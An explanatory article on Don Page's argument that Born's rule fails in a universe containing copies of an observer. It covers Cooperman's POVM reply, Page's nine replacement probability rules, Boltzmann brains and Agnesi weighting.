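# Don Page's "The Born Rule Dies": the probabilities of observations in a very large universe

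## What is Born's rule, and why does a very large universe put it in question?

Born's rule, proposed by Max Born in 1926, is the part of quantum theory that physicists use to calculate the probabilities of experimental outcomes. Don N. Page (2009), in *The Born Rule Dies*, argued that the rule fails if the universe is so large that it contains other copies of an observer, because it then cannot give that observer a set of probabilities that add up to 1 for what they will see. Page concluded that cosmology needs a different rule, and that the quantum state of the universe does not determine which one.

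### Born's rule for one electron

An electron has a property called spin. A suitable magnet sorts electrons by spin, and each electron comes out either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, quantum theory describes the electron by a quantum state, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate everything they can predict about it. The state may be a superposition, a sum in which both results appear:

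ψ = a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

Each term is a component of the state. The numbers a and b are amplitudes, which may be complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. In its simplest form, Born's rule gives "up" the probability |a|² and "down" the probability |b|². If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the electron has a 36% chance of coming out "up" and a 64% chance of coming out "down".

The dispute is about a more exact version of the rule, which Page (2010) gives alongside the simple one in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*. In this version, probabilities are the expectation values of a complete orthogonal set of projection operators. Each of these terms has a plain meaning for the electron.

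A projection operator represents a yes-or-no question, such as "is the spin up?" Applied to the state above, the operator P_up keeps the "up" component and deletes the other, leaving a|up⟩. Applying it again changes nothing. An operator's expectation value is its average in a given state. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the average answer is the probability of "yes", which for P_up is |a|².

The operators P_up and P_down are orthogonal, which means that applying one after the other gives zero, so no electron passes both tests. They are also complete, which means that together they cover every possible result and their sum is the operator that leaves every state unchanged. Their expectation values must therefore add up to 1, and probabilities that do so are called "normalized". If "up" and "down" did not exclude each other, the probabilities would not be guaranteed to add up to 1.

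### Why there might be copies

The exclusion is not in doubt within a single laboratory, but it becomes doubtful if the same laboratory exists twice. Page uses "copy" to mean an observer elsewhere in the universe whose internal state gives no clue that the location is different. Two observers who can tell that their surroundings differ are not copies, because that knowledge makes their internal states different.

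The case for copies comes mainly from inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of exponential expansion. Aguirre and Tegmark (2011), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, explain how inflation can produce infinite space. Inflation eventually stops at any given place, but the regions still inflating keep growing, so an initial volume V becomes roughly V·exp[(3H − 1/t_decay)t] after a time t, where H is the expansion rate and t_decay is the typical time inflation takes to stop. Inflation only works if growth outpaces decay for a while, and in most models it then does so forever. Each region where inflation has stopped is generally infinite if surfaces of equal energy density are taken as moments of time, and its contents are statistically uniform.

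Infinite space does not by itself imply exact repetition, since every region might differ from every other. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin argued that a region the size of our observable universe has only finitely many possible histories. Quantum theory limits how finely a history can be specified, so they divided spacetime into cells and the values of physical quantities into bins. For a single field they found at most about e^(10^244) histories. If infinitely many regions develop independently, then with probability 1 every history with a nonzero probability occurs infinitely often, as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. Garriga and Vilenkin called their argument plausible and far from rigorous.

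Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, roughly estimated the distance to the nearest exact copy of any given person at 10^(10^29) meters, a 1 followed by 10^29 zeros. The most distant observable objects are about 4 × 10^26 meters away. The estimate assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly. Space could instead close up on itself like a sphere or a doughnut, or matter could thin out beyond some distance, though Tegmark judged that observations disfavored these alternatives. Inflation is also open to doubt, since Aguirre and Tegmark note that theorists can easily construct versions that do end everywhere.

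Page's argument requires only two copies, which a finite universe could hold if inflation had made it large enough. An infinite universe adds a separate difficulty, because the fraction of copies that see a given result depends on how one counts them. Suppose that infinitely many copies see "up" and infinitely many see "down". Someone who counts one "up" for every "down" will conclude that half the copies see "up". Someone who counts two for every one will conclude that two thirds do, and neither will ever run out of copies to count. A finite universe avoids this difficulty, but Page's problem still arises there.

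Page uses snowflakes to explain why the problem went unnoticed for eighty years. A snowflake has perhaps 10^20 molecules, and he guesses that there are at least e^(10^10) ways to arrange them. The number of particles in the observable universe is far below e^(10^2.5), or about e^316. With so many possible arrangements and so little matter, probably no two irregular snowflakes in the observable universe are identical, though Page leaves open whether some perfectly regular crystals might repeat. Atoms and small molecules repeat all the time, but a laboratory with a physicist in it is much more complicated than a snowflake. A sufficiently detailed observation therefore happens only once within the part of the universe we can see, and physicists could safely ignore the possibility of a second one.

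### Two points of view

Tegmark distinguishes two ways of looking at a physical theory. A physicist studying the equations sees the world from outside, like a bird over a landscape. An observer living in the world the equations describe is like a frog in that landscape. In Page's version of the analogy, the bird is a hypothetical superobserver who knows what happens everywhere, and the frog knows only its own surroundings.

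These views involve two kinds of probability. A whole-universe probability is the probability that something is true of the universe as a whole, for example that "up" occurs somewhere in it. An observer's probability is the probability that one observer, who does not know which copy they are, sees "up". Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, call these "third-person" and "first-person" probabilities.

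The bird can use Born's rule. If there are laboratories at locations A and B, it can ask whether A got "up" while B got "down". There are four such joint results, which exclude each other and have probabilities that add up to 1. The frog cannot use these questions because it does not know whether it is at A or at B. It can only distinguish "up" from "down". Those two results exclude each other for the frog, but both can happen in the universe as a whole.

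The difficulty also arises in a classical universe, where the counterpart of Born's rule, as Page describes it, assigns 1 to whatever happens and 0 to whatever does not. If two different observations both happen, each gets a 1, and these values clearly aren't an observer's probabilities. Page suspects that the same mistake went unnoticed in quantum theory because its expectation values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and so look like an observer's probabilities.

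The larger difficulty, which cosmologists already called the measure problem, is how to assign probabilities to observations in a universe so large that almost every possible observation occurs somewhere. Most work on it has concerned the infinities, but Page claims that part of it would remain in a large, finite universe. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) describes the problem as not yet fully solved, although most approaches lead to similar conclusions.

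The clearest example of the problem is the Boltzmann brain, an observer produced by a rare random fluctuation, with false memories of an orderly past. Such fluctuations are extremely improbable in any one place, but if the universe lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains can greatly outnumber observers who evolved on planets. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes this problem in eternal inflation: one bubble of space contains a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so an observer picked at random would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. Anyone who concludes that they are a Boltzmann brain undermines that conclusion, because their knowledge of the physics behind it would probably be false too. *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls this predicament "cognitive instability", the physicist Sean Carroll's term, and points out that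 a description of the universe from outside does not determine which kind of observer anyone should believe they are.

### How the paper arose

The argument that led to Page's paper began with Boltzmann brains. In 2006 Page argued that the universe must be limited in space and time, because otherwise Boltzmann brains would far outnumber ordinary observers and make human observations untypical. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, objected to the premise that humans should expect to be typical of anything.

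James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, both at the University of California, Santa Barbara, imagined a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere holds far more intelligent beings than Earth does. They argued that it would be absurd to reject the theory merely because it makes humans a minority. Doing so would commit what they called the "selection fallacy", which treats us as if some physical process had drawn us at random from all intelligent beings, though there is no evidence of any such process. In their view, all we know is that our data exist at least once, so we should judge a theory by the probability it gives to that.

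Hartle and Srednicki's own toy model illustrates a consequence of this view. A universe goes through many cycles, each red or blue, and each cycle has probability p of containing an observer. We observe red. The probability that red is observed at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. If p is 0.1, this probability is almost exactly 1 in a theory with a thousand red cycles, and 0.99997 in a theory with a hundred red cycles and nine hundred blue ones. Seeing red is therefore almost no evidence for one theory over the other. Hartle and Srednicki accepted this result. They wrote that we cannot use our data to distinguish between two cosmological models if both make it certain that those data exist somewhere.

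Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, found that unacceptable. He agreed that nothing had physically selected us, but said we know that *we* observe these data, which is more than knowing that the data exist. He asked that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations add up to 1. Suppose one region contains an observer who sees result 1, and 999 regions contain observers who see result 2. Both results certainly exist, so their existence probabilities add up to 2. Page thought the reasonable probabilities for an observer are 0.001 and 0.999. He also pointed out that, under the rival standard, a theory on which every possible observation occurs would fit any data perfectly, and no evidence could count against it.

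In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), Bousso, Freivogel and Yang imagined two theories that disagree sharply about an electron's spin, so a single measurement should be enough to choose between them. On Hartle and Srednicki's standard, we couldn't choose without knowing how many other laboratories were running the same test. With enough laboratories, even the improbable result would turn up somewhere, so building a second one would weaken the evidence.

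Page (2008), in *Typicality Derived*, expressed the dispute in terms of projection operators. Two copies of an observer each toss two fair coins and count the heads. The probability that at least one copy counts no heads is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The probability is 3/4 for one head and 7/16 for two. These add up to 13/8, which is more than 1. Hartle and Srednicki avoid the excess by comparing only two alternatives, for example that a count of one head occurs somewhere (3/4) or nowhere (1/4). Page replied that no single observer could confirm that a count occurs nowhere.

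His second example is harder to dismiss. A billion separated observers each toss twenty coins, and one of them gets twenty tails. If the coins were fair, that observer had less than a one-in-a-million chance of this result, which is a good reason to suspect the coins. Yet with a billion observers tossing fair coins, someone was practically certain to get twenty tails. If all that mattered was that the result occurred somewhere, it would support the coins being fair. The coin example therefore shows that "our data exist somewhere" is too weak a summary of what an experimenter has learned. It does not refute the Jupiter example, where the question is whether humans and Jovians belong in the same group.

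At that point Page still had only one replacement to offer, which he called Eventual Quantum Mechanics. A long email debate with Hartle and Srednicki then convinced him that the quantum state alone does not determine what an observer should expect. In *Insufficiency of the Quantum State for Deducing Observational Probabilities* (2008), he listed several rules that start from the same quantum state but give observers different probabilities.

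*The Born Rule Dies*, a preprint from March 2009, proves that Born's rule cannot be one of those rules. Page credits the physicist Donald Marolf with suggesting a proof. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* under a milder title, *The Born Rule Fails in Cosmology*, which Page also used for a talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada that July. Two laboratories with one spin measurement in each are enough to show the puzzle. If one copy of an observer sees "up" and another sees "down", what probability should an observer who could be either copy assign to "up"?

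## How does Page prove that Born's rule fails, and does a broader definition save it?

The natural answer is one half. Page's claim is that Born's rule, as he defines it, cannot deliver that half. To see why, call "up" result 1 and "down" result 2, and write |12⟩ for a universe in which the laboratory at A gets 1 and the laboratory at B gets 2. The universe may be in any superposition of the four joint results:

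ψ = b₁₁|11⟩ + b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩ + b₂₂|22⟩

The squared sizes of the amplitudes add up to 1. To use Born's rule, an observer needs two orthogonal projection operators, one for "I see 1" and one for "I see 2".

### The "somewhere" operator

An observer who does not know their location could try the question "does result 1 occur somewhere?" Page builds the operator for this question out of local ones. Let P₁ᴬ represent "is the result at A 1?", and let I be the identity operator, which leaves every state unchanged. Then I − P₁ᴬ represents "is the result at A something other than 1?" Multiplying this by the matching operator for B gives "is 1 absent everywhere?", and subtracting the product from I gives "does 1 occur somewhere?":

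I − (I − P₁ᴬ)(I − P₁ᴮ) = |11⟩⟨11| + |12⟩⟨12| + |21⟩⟨21|

Here |11⟩⟨11| is the projection operator that keeps the |11⟩ component and deletes the others. The sum is also a projection operator, and it gives the correct probability that result 1 occurs somewhere in the universe. In the state |12⟩, however, results 1 and 2 both certainly occur somewhere, so each gets probability 1 and the probabilities add up to 2.

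For a general state the total is 1 + |b₁₂|² + |b₂₁|², so the excess over 1 is the probability that the two laboratories get different results. The operators for "1 somewhere" and "2 somewhere" are not orthogonal, because both results occur in the state |12⟩.

### The proof for two laboratories

Some other pair of operators might do better, so a proof has to rule out every pair. Page starts from two premises. The first, the No Extra Vision Principle, is that an observation with zero amplitude everywhere in the quantum state has probability zero. The second, the Probability Symmetry Principle, is that two different observations are equally probable if the state contains a definite and equal number of each.

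In |11⟩ nobody sees result 2, so result 1 has probability 1 and result 2 has probability 0. In |22⟩ the probabilities are reversed. Every superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩ contains exactly one observation of each result, whatever the amplitudes, so both results have probability ½.

| State of the universe | Probability of seeing 1 | Probability of seeing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| \|11⟩ | 1 | 0 |
| \|22⟩ | 0 | 1 |
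| any b₁₂\|12⟩ + b₂₁\|21⟩ | ½ | ½ |

Suppose a projection operator P₁ gave the middle column. Its expectation value is 1 in |11⟩ and 0 in |22⟩, so it must leave |11⟩ unchanged and map |22⟩ to zero. It therefore equals |11⟩⟨11| plus some projection operator that acts only on superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩.

Those superpositions form a two-dimensional space, and a projection operator on such a space can do only three things. It can delete every state, which gives probability 0 for every state. It can keep every state, which gives probability 1 for every state. Or it can keep one direction and delete the perpendicular one, which gives 1 for states along the kept direction and 0 for states along the deleted one. None of these gives ½ for every state, so P₁ does not exist.

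Two examples show how the attempts fail. An operator that keeps the direction |12⟩ represents the question "is the result at A 1?" and gives 1 in |12⟩ and 0 in |21⟩, instead of the desired ½ in both. An operator that keeps the direction (|12⟩ + |21⟩)/√2 gives ½ in both states, but it gives 1 when the universe is in that equal superposition.

Nothing in this argument is infinite, so a solution to the infinities of eternal inflation would leave the problem where it was.

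Quantum uncertainty doesn't cause the problem either, because both results are certain in the state |12⟩ and a superobserver would know them. The observer is uncertain only about their location, as in the classical universe described earlier. For that classical case, Page suggests dividing the number of times an observation happens, or the time it lasts, by the total for all observations. With one observation of each kind, each has a probability of ½.

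### Can one reject the premises?

One way to save Born's rule is to count only the observations made at one location. If only the laboratory at A counts, the operators P₁ᴬ and P₂ᴬ are orthogonal and complete, and the rule works. Page suggests that one could choose the location without a label by taking the observation with the smallest root-mean-square distance to all the others. He calls such choices ad hoc and unlikely to be how nature works, though he does not reject them completely. A simpler objection is that in the state |12⟩ the rule gives result 2 a probability of zero, even though the observer at B sees 2.

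Giving one copy more weight than the other doesn't save Born's rule, as long as both get some. In March 2010 Page replaced the symmetry principle with a weaker premise: the probability of seeing 1 must be a weighted average of its probabilities at A and at B, with some positive weight on each. If A has weight 0.99 and B has 0.01, the average for superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩ always lies between 0.01 and 0.99. Every projection operator gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 for at least one of these states, so none can match the average for all of them. The failure extends to a range of neighboring states. Page used this version again in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014). It is the better proof because a critic who rejects its premise must give one of the copies no weight.

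Page justifies equal weights by arguing that the two observations differ only in their contents and locations, and he sees no reason why location should matter. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that probabilities about which observer one is, including those in a cosmological multiverse, cannot be derived directly from the structure of the physical world, and that any principle added to supply them is a bare postulate. On that view, Page's symmetry principle may be sensible, but it does not follow from physics.

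Another way to try to save Born's rule is to choose the operators after seeing the state. For |12⟩ one could pick the direction (|12⟩ + |21⟩)/√2 and get ½, and for the equal superposition one could pick |12⟩ and again get ½. In *Born Again*, Page (2009) excludes this with the Prior Rule Principle, under which the rule for extracting probabilities must be fixed before anyone specifies the state. Without it, a theorist could equally pick operators that give 0.9, and the quantum state would not constrain the probabilities. The original proof relied on this premise without stating it. Making it explicit let Page shorten the argument to superpositions of |12⟩ and |21⟩ alone and drop the No Extra Vision Principle.

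In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved that, in a space of three or more dimensions, every assignment of probabilities to projection operators that adds up to 1 for each complete orthogonal set has the form of Born's rule. Page argues that this theorem need not protect Born's rule here, because it applies only to the probabilities of projection operators. "The result at A is 1" corresponds to a projection operator on the state of the universe, but "I see 1", said by someone who could be at A or at B, does not.

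### Cooperman's reply

Joshua Cooperman, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, accepted the proof and thought the symmetry principle plausible and desirable, but he objected to Page's definition of Born's rule. In *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology*, Cooperman (2010) argued that the rule properly includes generalized measurements, which physicists describe with a positive operator valued measure (POVM).

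A POVM is a set of positive operators, one for each result, that add up to the identity. "Positive" means that an operator's expectation value is never negative in any state. Since the expectation values also always add up to 1, they can serve as probabilities. The operators do not have to be orthogonal, and applying one twice may differ from applying it once.

For example, an experimenter might toss a fair coin to decide which of two electrons, A or B, to measure. She measures that electron's spin and writes down the result without noting which electron it came from. The operator for writing "up" is half the projection operator for "A is up" plus half the one for "B is up". This operator belongs to a POVM but is not a projection operator.

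Cooperman notes that experimenters now commonly make generalized measurements, for instance to distinguish non-orthogonal quantum states. His definition is also a standard one. *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable* (2024) presents the POVM formula as the generalization of Born's rule to arbitrary experiments, with projection operators as the special case of an ideal measurement.

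For two laboratories Cooperman uses a pair of operators that he credits to the physicist William Wootters:

Q₁ = |11⟩⟨11| + ½(|12⟩⟨12| + |21⟩⟨21|)

Q₂ = |22⟩⟨22| + ½(|12⟩⟨12| + |21⟩⟨21|)

Their sum is the identity. In a general state, the expectation value of Q₁ is |b₁₁|² + ½(|b₁₂|² + |b₂₁|²). This equals 1 in |11⟩, 0 in |22⟩ and ½ in every superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩, as the two principles require. If the four joint results |11⟩, |12⟩, |21⟩ and |22⟩ have whole-universe probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, an observer has probability 0.6 of seeing 1 and 0.4 of seeing 2. Applying Q₁ twice turns the ½ into ¼, so Q₁ is not a projection operator and Page's proof does not exclude it.

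For two laboratories, Cooperman's operators are the only ones the principles allow. A positive operator whose expectation value is 0 in some state must send that state to zero, so Q₁ sends |22⟩ to zero and Q₂ sends |11⟩ to zero. Since the two operators add up to the identity, Q₁ leaves |11⟩ unchanged. On the remaining space, Q₁ has expectation value ½ in every state, so it must be half the identity there.

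### Does the broader definition solve the problem?

Q₁ is also the coin operator, ½P₁ᴬ + ½P₁ᴮ. In the laboratory the coin is a physical object, so a physicist can describe it together with the electrons and use an ordinary projection operator for "heads and A is up, or tails and B is up". According to Neumark's theorem, an auxiliary system can always turn a generalized measurement into one with projection operators. But Cooperman acknowledges that an observer in the universe has no access to a system outside the copies, so he assumes as a working hypothesis that observers can in principle carry out any generalized measurement directly.

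The two factors of ½ in Q₁ come from the symmetry principle, since no coin toss decides which copy an observer is. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) raise this objection to Cooperman in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*. They write the observer's probability as p_A times the probability at A plus p_B times the probability at B, and point out that the quantum state does not determine p_A and p_B. In their view, a POVM introduces equivalent numbers in an equally ad hoc way. They are right about where the numbers come from, because 0.9P₁ᴬ + 0.1P₁ᴮ also belongs to a valid POVM and nothing in measurement theory favors Q₁ over it. The apparatus determines which POVM applies in a laboratory, but Page's universe needs a further principle to determine this.

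Cooperman acknowledges that his "conclusions rest on a redefinition of the Born rule" and that the measure problem "remains outstanding". He still thinks the choice of definition matters, because under Page's definition physicists would have to abandon or substantially modify their most successful theory.

That overstates how much Page changes. He leaves the quantum state and the laws of motion alone, and he had been using positive operators for years. Page (1995), in *Sensible Quantum Mechanics*, proposed that the measure of a set of conscious perceptions is the expectation value of a positive "awareness operator". Page (2017), in *Possibilities for Probabilities*, continued to favor such operators and to reserve the name "Born's rule" for projection operators. For a fixed number of copies, Page and Cooperman can therefore write down the same operators and disagree only about what to call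 them. They differ in substance when Page makes the probabilities add up to 1 by dividing by a total that depends on the quantum state. The resulting operators vary with the state, which Cooperman also counts as a change to Born's rule.

Cooperman also argued that the failure is not peculiar to cosmology, claiming that two identical particles produce it even without the symmetry principle. This argument contains a slip, because it relies on the equation w² = w, which has the solutions 0 and 1, and Cooperman uses only 1. If 0 is also allowed, suitable projection operators do exist. One of them keeps |11⟩ and the combination (|12⟩ − |21⟩)/√2, and the other keeps |22⟩ and (|12⟩ + |21⟩)/√2. They give probabilities of 0 or 1 where the symmetry principle requires ½, so the comparison with identical particles holds only if one accepts that principle.

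### Three laboratories

With three laboratories, the two principles no longer determine the POVM. Suppose each laboratory gets result 1 or 2 and the state is |112⟩. The No Extra Vision Principle does not apply because both results occur, and the Probability Symmetry Principle does not apply because they occur in unequal numbers. The probability of seeing 1 could therefore be any number from 0 to 1, and one can construct a POVM for each value.

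Counting copies gives a probability of ⅔. Two of the replacement rules that Page lists give ½, because each result exists. The principles even permit a probability of 1, as in a majority vote, but Page's March 2010 premise rules this out by giving some weight to the copy that sees 2.

Cooperman's general operator is the average of the local projection operators over all the copies, which gives ⅔. He says he has not shown that it is the only POVM that meets the requirements, and that if there were others, physicists would presumably look for a physical principle to choose between them. Page had already stated one, the Probability Fraction Principle: if each observation makes up a definite fraction of all observations, its probability is that fraction. This implies the symmetry principle and settles the case of |112⟩, but not how to combine components of the quantum state that contain different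 numbers of observers and different fractions of each result.

Cooperman doubted that such components belong in a single state. In the superposition |1⟩ + |11⟩, the first term describes one laboratory and the second describes two. He saw no mathematical obstacle to adding them but thought the sum made no physical sense, because in standard quantum theory, different physical systems have different spaces of states.

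Yet physicists routinely add such terms when the number of particles can change. They use Fock space, which combines the spaces of states for zero particles, one particle, two particles and so on into one. Laser light, for example, is usually described as a superposition of different numbers of photons, and the number of photons is a property of the electromagnetic field. The number of laboratories could likewise be a property of the fields that fill the universe. Physicists do exclude some superpositions, such as those of different total electric charge, but the number of laboratories is not a conserved charge. A better reason for caution is that there is no complete quantum theory of gravity, and so no agreed space of states for universes of different sizes.

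Cooperman's doubt does not affect the two-laboratory proof, because the number of copies there is always two. It matters more for choosing a replacement for Born's rule. Two of Page's main candidates, volume weighting and volume averaging, would always give the same probabilities if the number of regions were fixed, and can differ only if the quantum state includes universes of different sizes.

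## What rules could replace Born's rule, and what do they predict?

Any replacement must combine components of the quantum state that describe universes of different sizes, with different numbers of observers. In *The Born Rule Dies*, Page listed nine such rules. He divided each universe into regions that hold either one observer or none. Each rule gives every possible observation a relative probability p_j, then divides it by the total for all observations, so that the final probabilities P_j = p_j/Σ_k p_k add up to 1.

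### The nine rules

Rule 1 treats all observations that occur anywhere in the quantum state as equally probable. Rule 2 takes the probability that an observation occurs somewhere, given by the "somewhere" operator, and divides it by the total for all observations. Volume weighting (rule 3) uses the expected number of times an observation occurs. Volume averaging (rule 4) uses the expected fraction of all regions in which it occurs, counting empty regions. Observational averaging (rule 5) uses its expected share of all observations made. Rules 6 to 9 raise the relative probabilities of rules 2 to 5 to a positive power c before dividing by their total.

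Suppose the quantum state is an equal superposition of two universes. The smaller has 10 regions and 2 ordinary observers, who both make the same observation. The larger has 1,000 regions and 20 Boltzmann brains, which all share a different observation. In the table, N is the number of regions in a universe, N_O is the number with an observer, and N_j is the number with observation j. Angle brackets stand for the average over universes, weighted by the probability of each universe, which is ½ here.

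| Rule | Relative probability p_j | p for ordinary | p for Boltzmann | Probability of being ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if j occurs in any component, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | probability that N_j is at least 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3, volume weighting | ⟨N_j⟩ | 1 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 4, volume averaging | ⟨N_j/N⟩ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10/11 |
| 5, observational averaging | ⟨N_j/N_O⟩ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

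Volume weighting favors the Boltzmann brains because there are ten times as many of them. Volume averaging favors the ordinary observers because they fill a fifth of their universe, while the Boltzmann brains fill a fiftieth of theirs. Under observational averaging, the probability of being ordinary equals the probability of the smaller universe, because everyone there is ordinary, regardless of how many observers there are or how much of their universe they fill.

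Rules 1, 2 and 5 agree only because the example is so simple. If the smaller universe had a probability of 0.9, rule 1 would still give ½, while rules 2 and 5 would give 0.9. Rules 2 and 5 differ when one universe contains both observations in unequal numbers.

Observational averaging is the natural rule if the quantum state collapses at random to one universe and an observer is equally likely to be anyone in it. Page had once assumed that volume weighting was the rule in the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse, and concluded that observations could in principle distinguish many worlds from collapse. By 2009 he still thought that evidence for rule 3 or 4 over rule 5 would favor many worlds, but he no longer thought that evidence for rule 5 would necessarily favor collapse, since rule 5 could hold without it.

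### Why Page preferred volume averaging

Page also compared the rules using very rough figures for our own universe. He divided space into regions the size of a human brain. One component of his state represents the observable universe today, which has about 10^84 of these regions, with human brains in about 10^10 of them. The other represents the same part of the universe at 10^56 times its present age, when it has expanded to about 10^(10^56) regions and ordinary observers have died out. He assumed that Boltzmann brains occupy a fraction 10^(−10^42) of those regions, which is still 10^(10^56 − 10^42) regions.

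With equal amplitudes, volume weighting gives a probability of about 10^−(10^56 − 10^42 − 10) of being an ordinary human. Volume averaging instead gives a probability of about 10^−(10^42 − 74) of being a Boltzmann brain, because humans occupy a fraction 10^−74 of today's regions, vastly more than the 10^(−10^42) for Boltzmann brains. Observational averaging again gives ½.

Page treats the rule as part of the theory under test, so a rule gains support if it makes our observations probable. Rules 1 and 2 do badly because they spread probability almost evenly over a huge number of possible observations. Volume weighting does badly because it favors the observations of Boltzmann brains, which would mostly be disordered, while ours are orderly.

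Page's objection to observational averaging is less direct. The rule gives a universe with almost no life as much weight as one full of life if both have the same whole-universe probability. Page suspects that most components are hostile to life and the few observers in them are very different from us. Volume averaging gives more weight to components where observers are dense, which could also partly explain why the constants of physics look finely tuned for life. He set rules 6 to 9 aside because nothing explains their exponent.

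Volume averaging is therefore the best of the nine only if the true quantum state resembles the one in the example. If the universe ended before Boltzmann brains became numerous, volume weighting would cause no problem, and Page acknowledged that a simpler solution to the Boltzmann brain problem might make it viable. Oddly, volume averaging also depends on regions with no observers. If the smaller universe in the first example gained 9,990 empty regions, the probability of being ordinary would fall from 10/11 to 1/101, even though no observer would notice the change. The other two averages would not change.

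### Volume averaging from a single region

In *Born Again*, Page reached volume averaging by applying Born's rule to one typical region instead of the whole universe. The procedure uses a density matrix, which describes a system that is part of a larger one or whose exact quantum state is uncertain.

Page first removes any interference between universes of different sizes. For each size, he works out the density matrix of every region by ignoring all the others, and averages these matrices over the regions. He then averages the results over the sizes, weighting each size by its whole-universe probability. This gives a density matrix for a single region, and ordinary projection operators can distinguish an empty region from each kind of observation.

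In the small example, this region contains an ordinary observer with probability 0.1, a Boltzmann brain with probability 0.01 and nobody with probability 0.89. Anyone asking the question knows their region is not empty, so they can drop the 0.89 and divide 0.1 by the remaining 0.11. This gives a probability of 10/11 that they are an ordinary observer, the same result as volume averaging.

Page considered his procedure simpler and more natural than the corresponding procedures for the other rules, but the difference is slight. His amounts to picking a universe by Born's rule, picking one of its regions at random, and starting again if the region is empty. Multiplying each universe's weight by its number of regions gives volume weighting instead. Picking only from the occupied regions of the chosen universe gives observational averaging. The density matrix makes the choice between these rules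 easy to see but doesn't determine which one to use.

### Is volume weighting safe from Boltzmann brains?

Before the final division, the relative probabilities in the small example add up to 2, 1, 11, 0.11 and 1 for rules 1 to 5. The total for rule 2 is 1 only because neither universe contains both kinds of observer. Observational averaging is the only rule whose total is 1 whenever every component contains an observer. The total is the expected number of observations for volume weighting and the expected fraction of occupied regions for volume averaging, and both generally depend on the quantum state.

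This matters for the claim that a POVM, the broader kind of measurement described earlier, can replace Page's rules. The probability of being ordinary is 1 in the smaller universe alone and 0 in the larger universe alone. Any POVM that gives these values must give ½ for the equal superposition, because a POVM operator with expectation values of 1 and 0 in the two universes has no interference term between them. Volume weighting gives 1/11 and volume averaging gives 10/11, so neither is a POVM in this case.

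Volume weighting can have a Boltzmann brain problem even when it is a POVM. Cooperman doubted this because he identified volume weighting with his own POVM and so regarded it as "simply quantum measurement theory". He had in mind a fixed number of copies, all of which make an observation, and in that case rules 3, 4 and 5 coincide and are a POVM. But a POVM guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1, whichever observers are in the majority. If 2 of 22 copies are ordinary and 20 are Boltzmann brains, his operator gives a probability of 1/11 of being ordinary.

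His doubt also does not apply to the case that worried Page, where the number of regions varies. There Cooperman's operators use averaging rather than volume weighting. They divide by the number of copies in each component (volume averaging) or, if only some of the copies observe, by the number that do (observational averaging).

### A universe that never ends

Page's cosmic example treats the present and the far future as alternatives in a superposition. If they are instead successive stages of one universe, they belong to the same component, and Boltzmann brains still dominate when we average over all of it. For a single universe of 1,010 regions with 2 ordinary observers and 20 Boltzmann brains, all three averages give a probability of 1/11 for an ordinary observer's observation. Page therefore averages over space separately at each moment. He relies on an approximation in quantum cosmology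 in which the quantum state gives each successive stage of space a probability proportional to its duration.

Even so, an endless future is a problem for both volume weighting and volume averaging. In an almost empty universe, Boltzmann brains should appear at a constant rate per unit of volume and time. As space expands exponentially, the number appearing each year grows exponentially too, so the total used by volume weighting is infinite. Volume averaging divides by the volume at each moment, which leaves a tiny constant, but any positive constant adds up to infinity over endless time. Ordinary observers presumably exist only for a finite period. With the density from the cosmic example, Boltzmann brains would overtake them after very roughly 10^42 times the universe's present age under volume weighting. Volume averaging would only delay this to about 10^(10^42) times the present age.

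To make the sum over time finite, Page (2011), in *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology*, proposed giving later moments less weight:

p_j = Σ_g p(g) ∫ n_j(t) dt/(1 + t²)

Here g is a possible spacetime, p(g) is its probability, and n_j(t) is the average density of observation j across space at time t. Page measures t from the Big Bang in Planck units, each about 5 × 10^−44 seconds. The weighting is named after the curve y = 1/(1 + x²), known as the witch of Agnesi after the mathematician Maria Gaetana Agnesi. The area under the curve from zero to infinity is π/2, so an endless future contributes only a finite amount. The universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times old, so the weighting reduces the contribution of ordinary observers by a factor of roughly 10^61. This reduction is negligible beside the factor of about 10^(10^42) by which ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann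 brains per unit of volume.

One could instead keep volume weighting and suppress late times exponentially, but the suppression would have to outpace the fastest expansion anywhere. It would then overwhelmingly favor observers who appear as early as possible, a bias cosmologists call the youngness problem. Agnesi weighting with volume averaging has a much milder form of this bias. Page calculated that it would count an observation at the birth of the solar system about 31 times as much as one near its end, with a factor of 4 from the time weighting and 7.75 from the growth of space.

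That bias could in principle be tested. The physicist Brandon Carter had estimated how many "hard steps" evolution needed to produce intelligent life, where a hard step is one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. If life on Earth has a billion years left, his method gives about 5 steps without the new weights and about 16 with them. Nobody knows the true number well enough to decide between the two.

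Page argues for Agnesi weighting on the grounds that it needs fewer assumptions about the distant future. The scale-factor measure, a popular alternative, stops counting once space has expanded by a certain amount. It avoids Boltzmann brains only if every kind of empty space that can support observers gives rise to new regions faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. Page thought this condition would be hard to meet if there are exponentially many kinds. Boltzmann brains might be less of a problem than he supposes, since the physicist Edward Witten told him that he did not believe they form in a vacuum.

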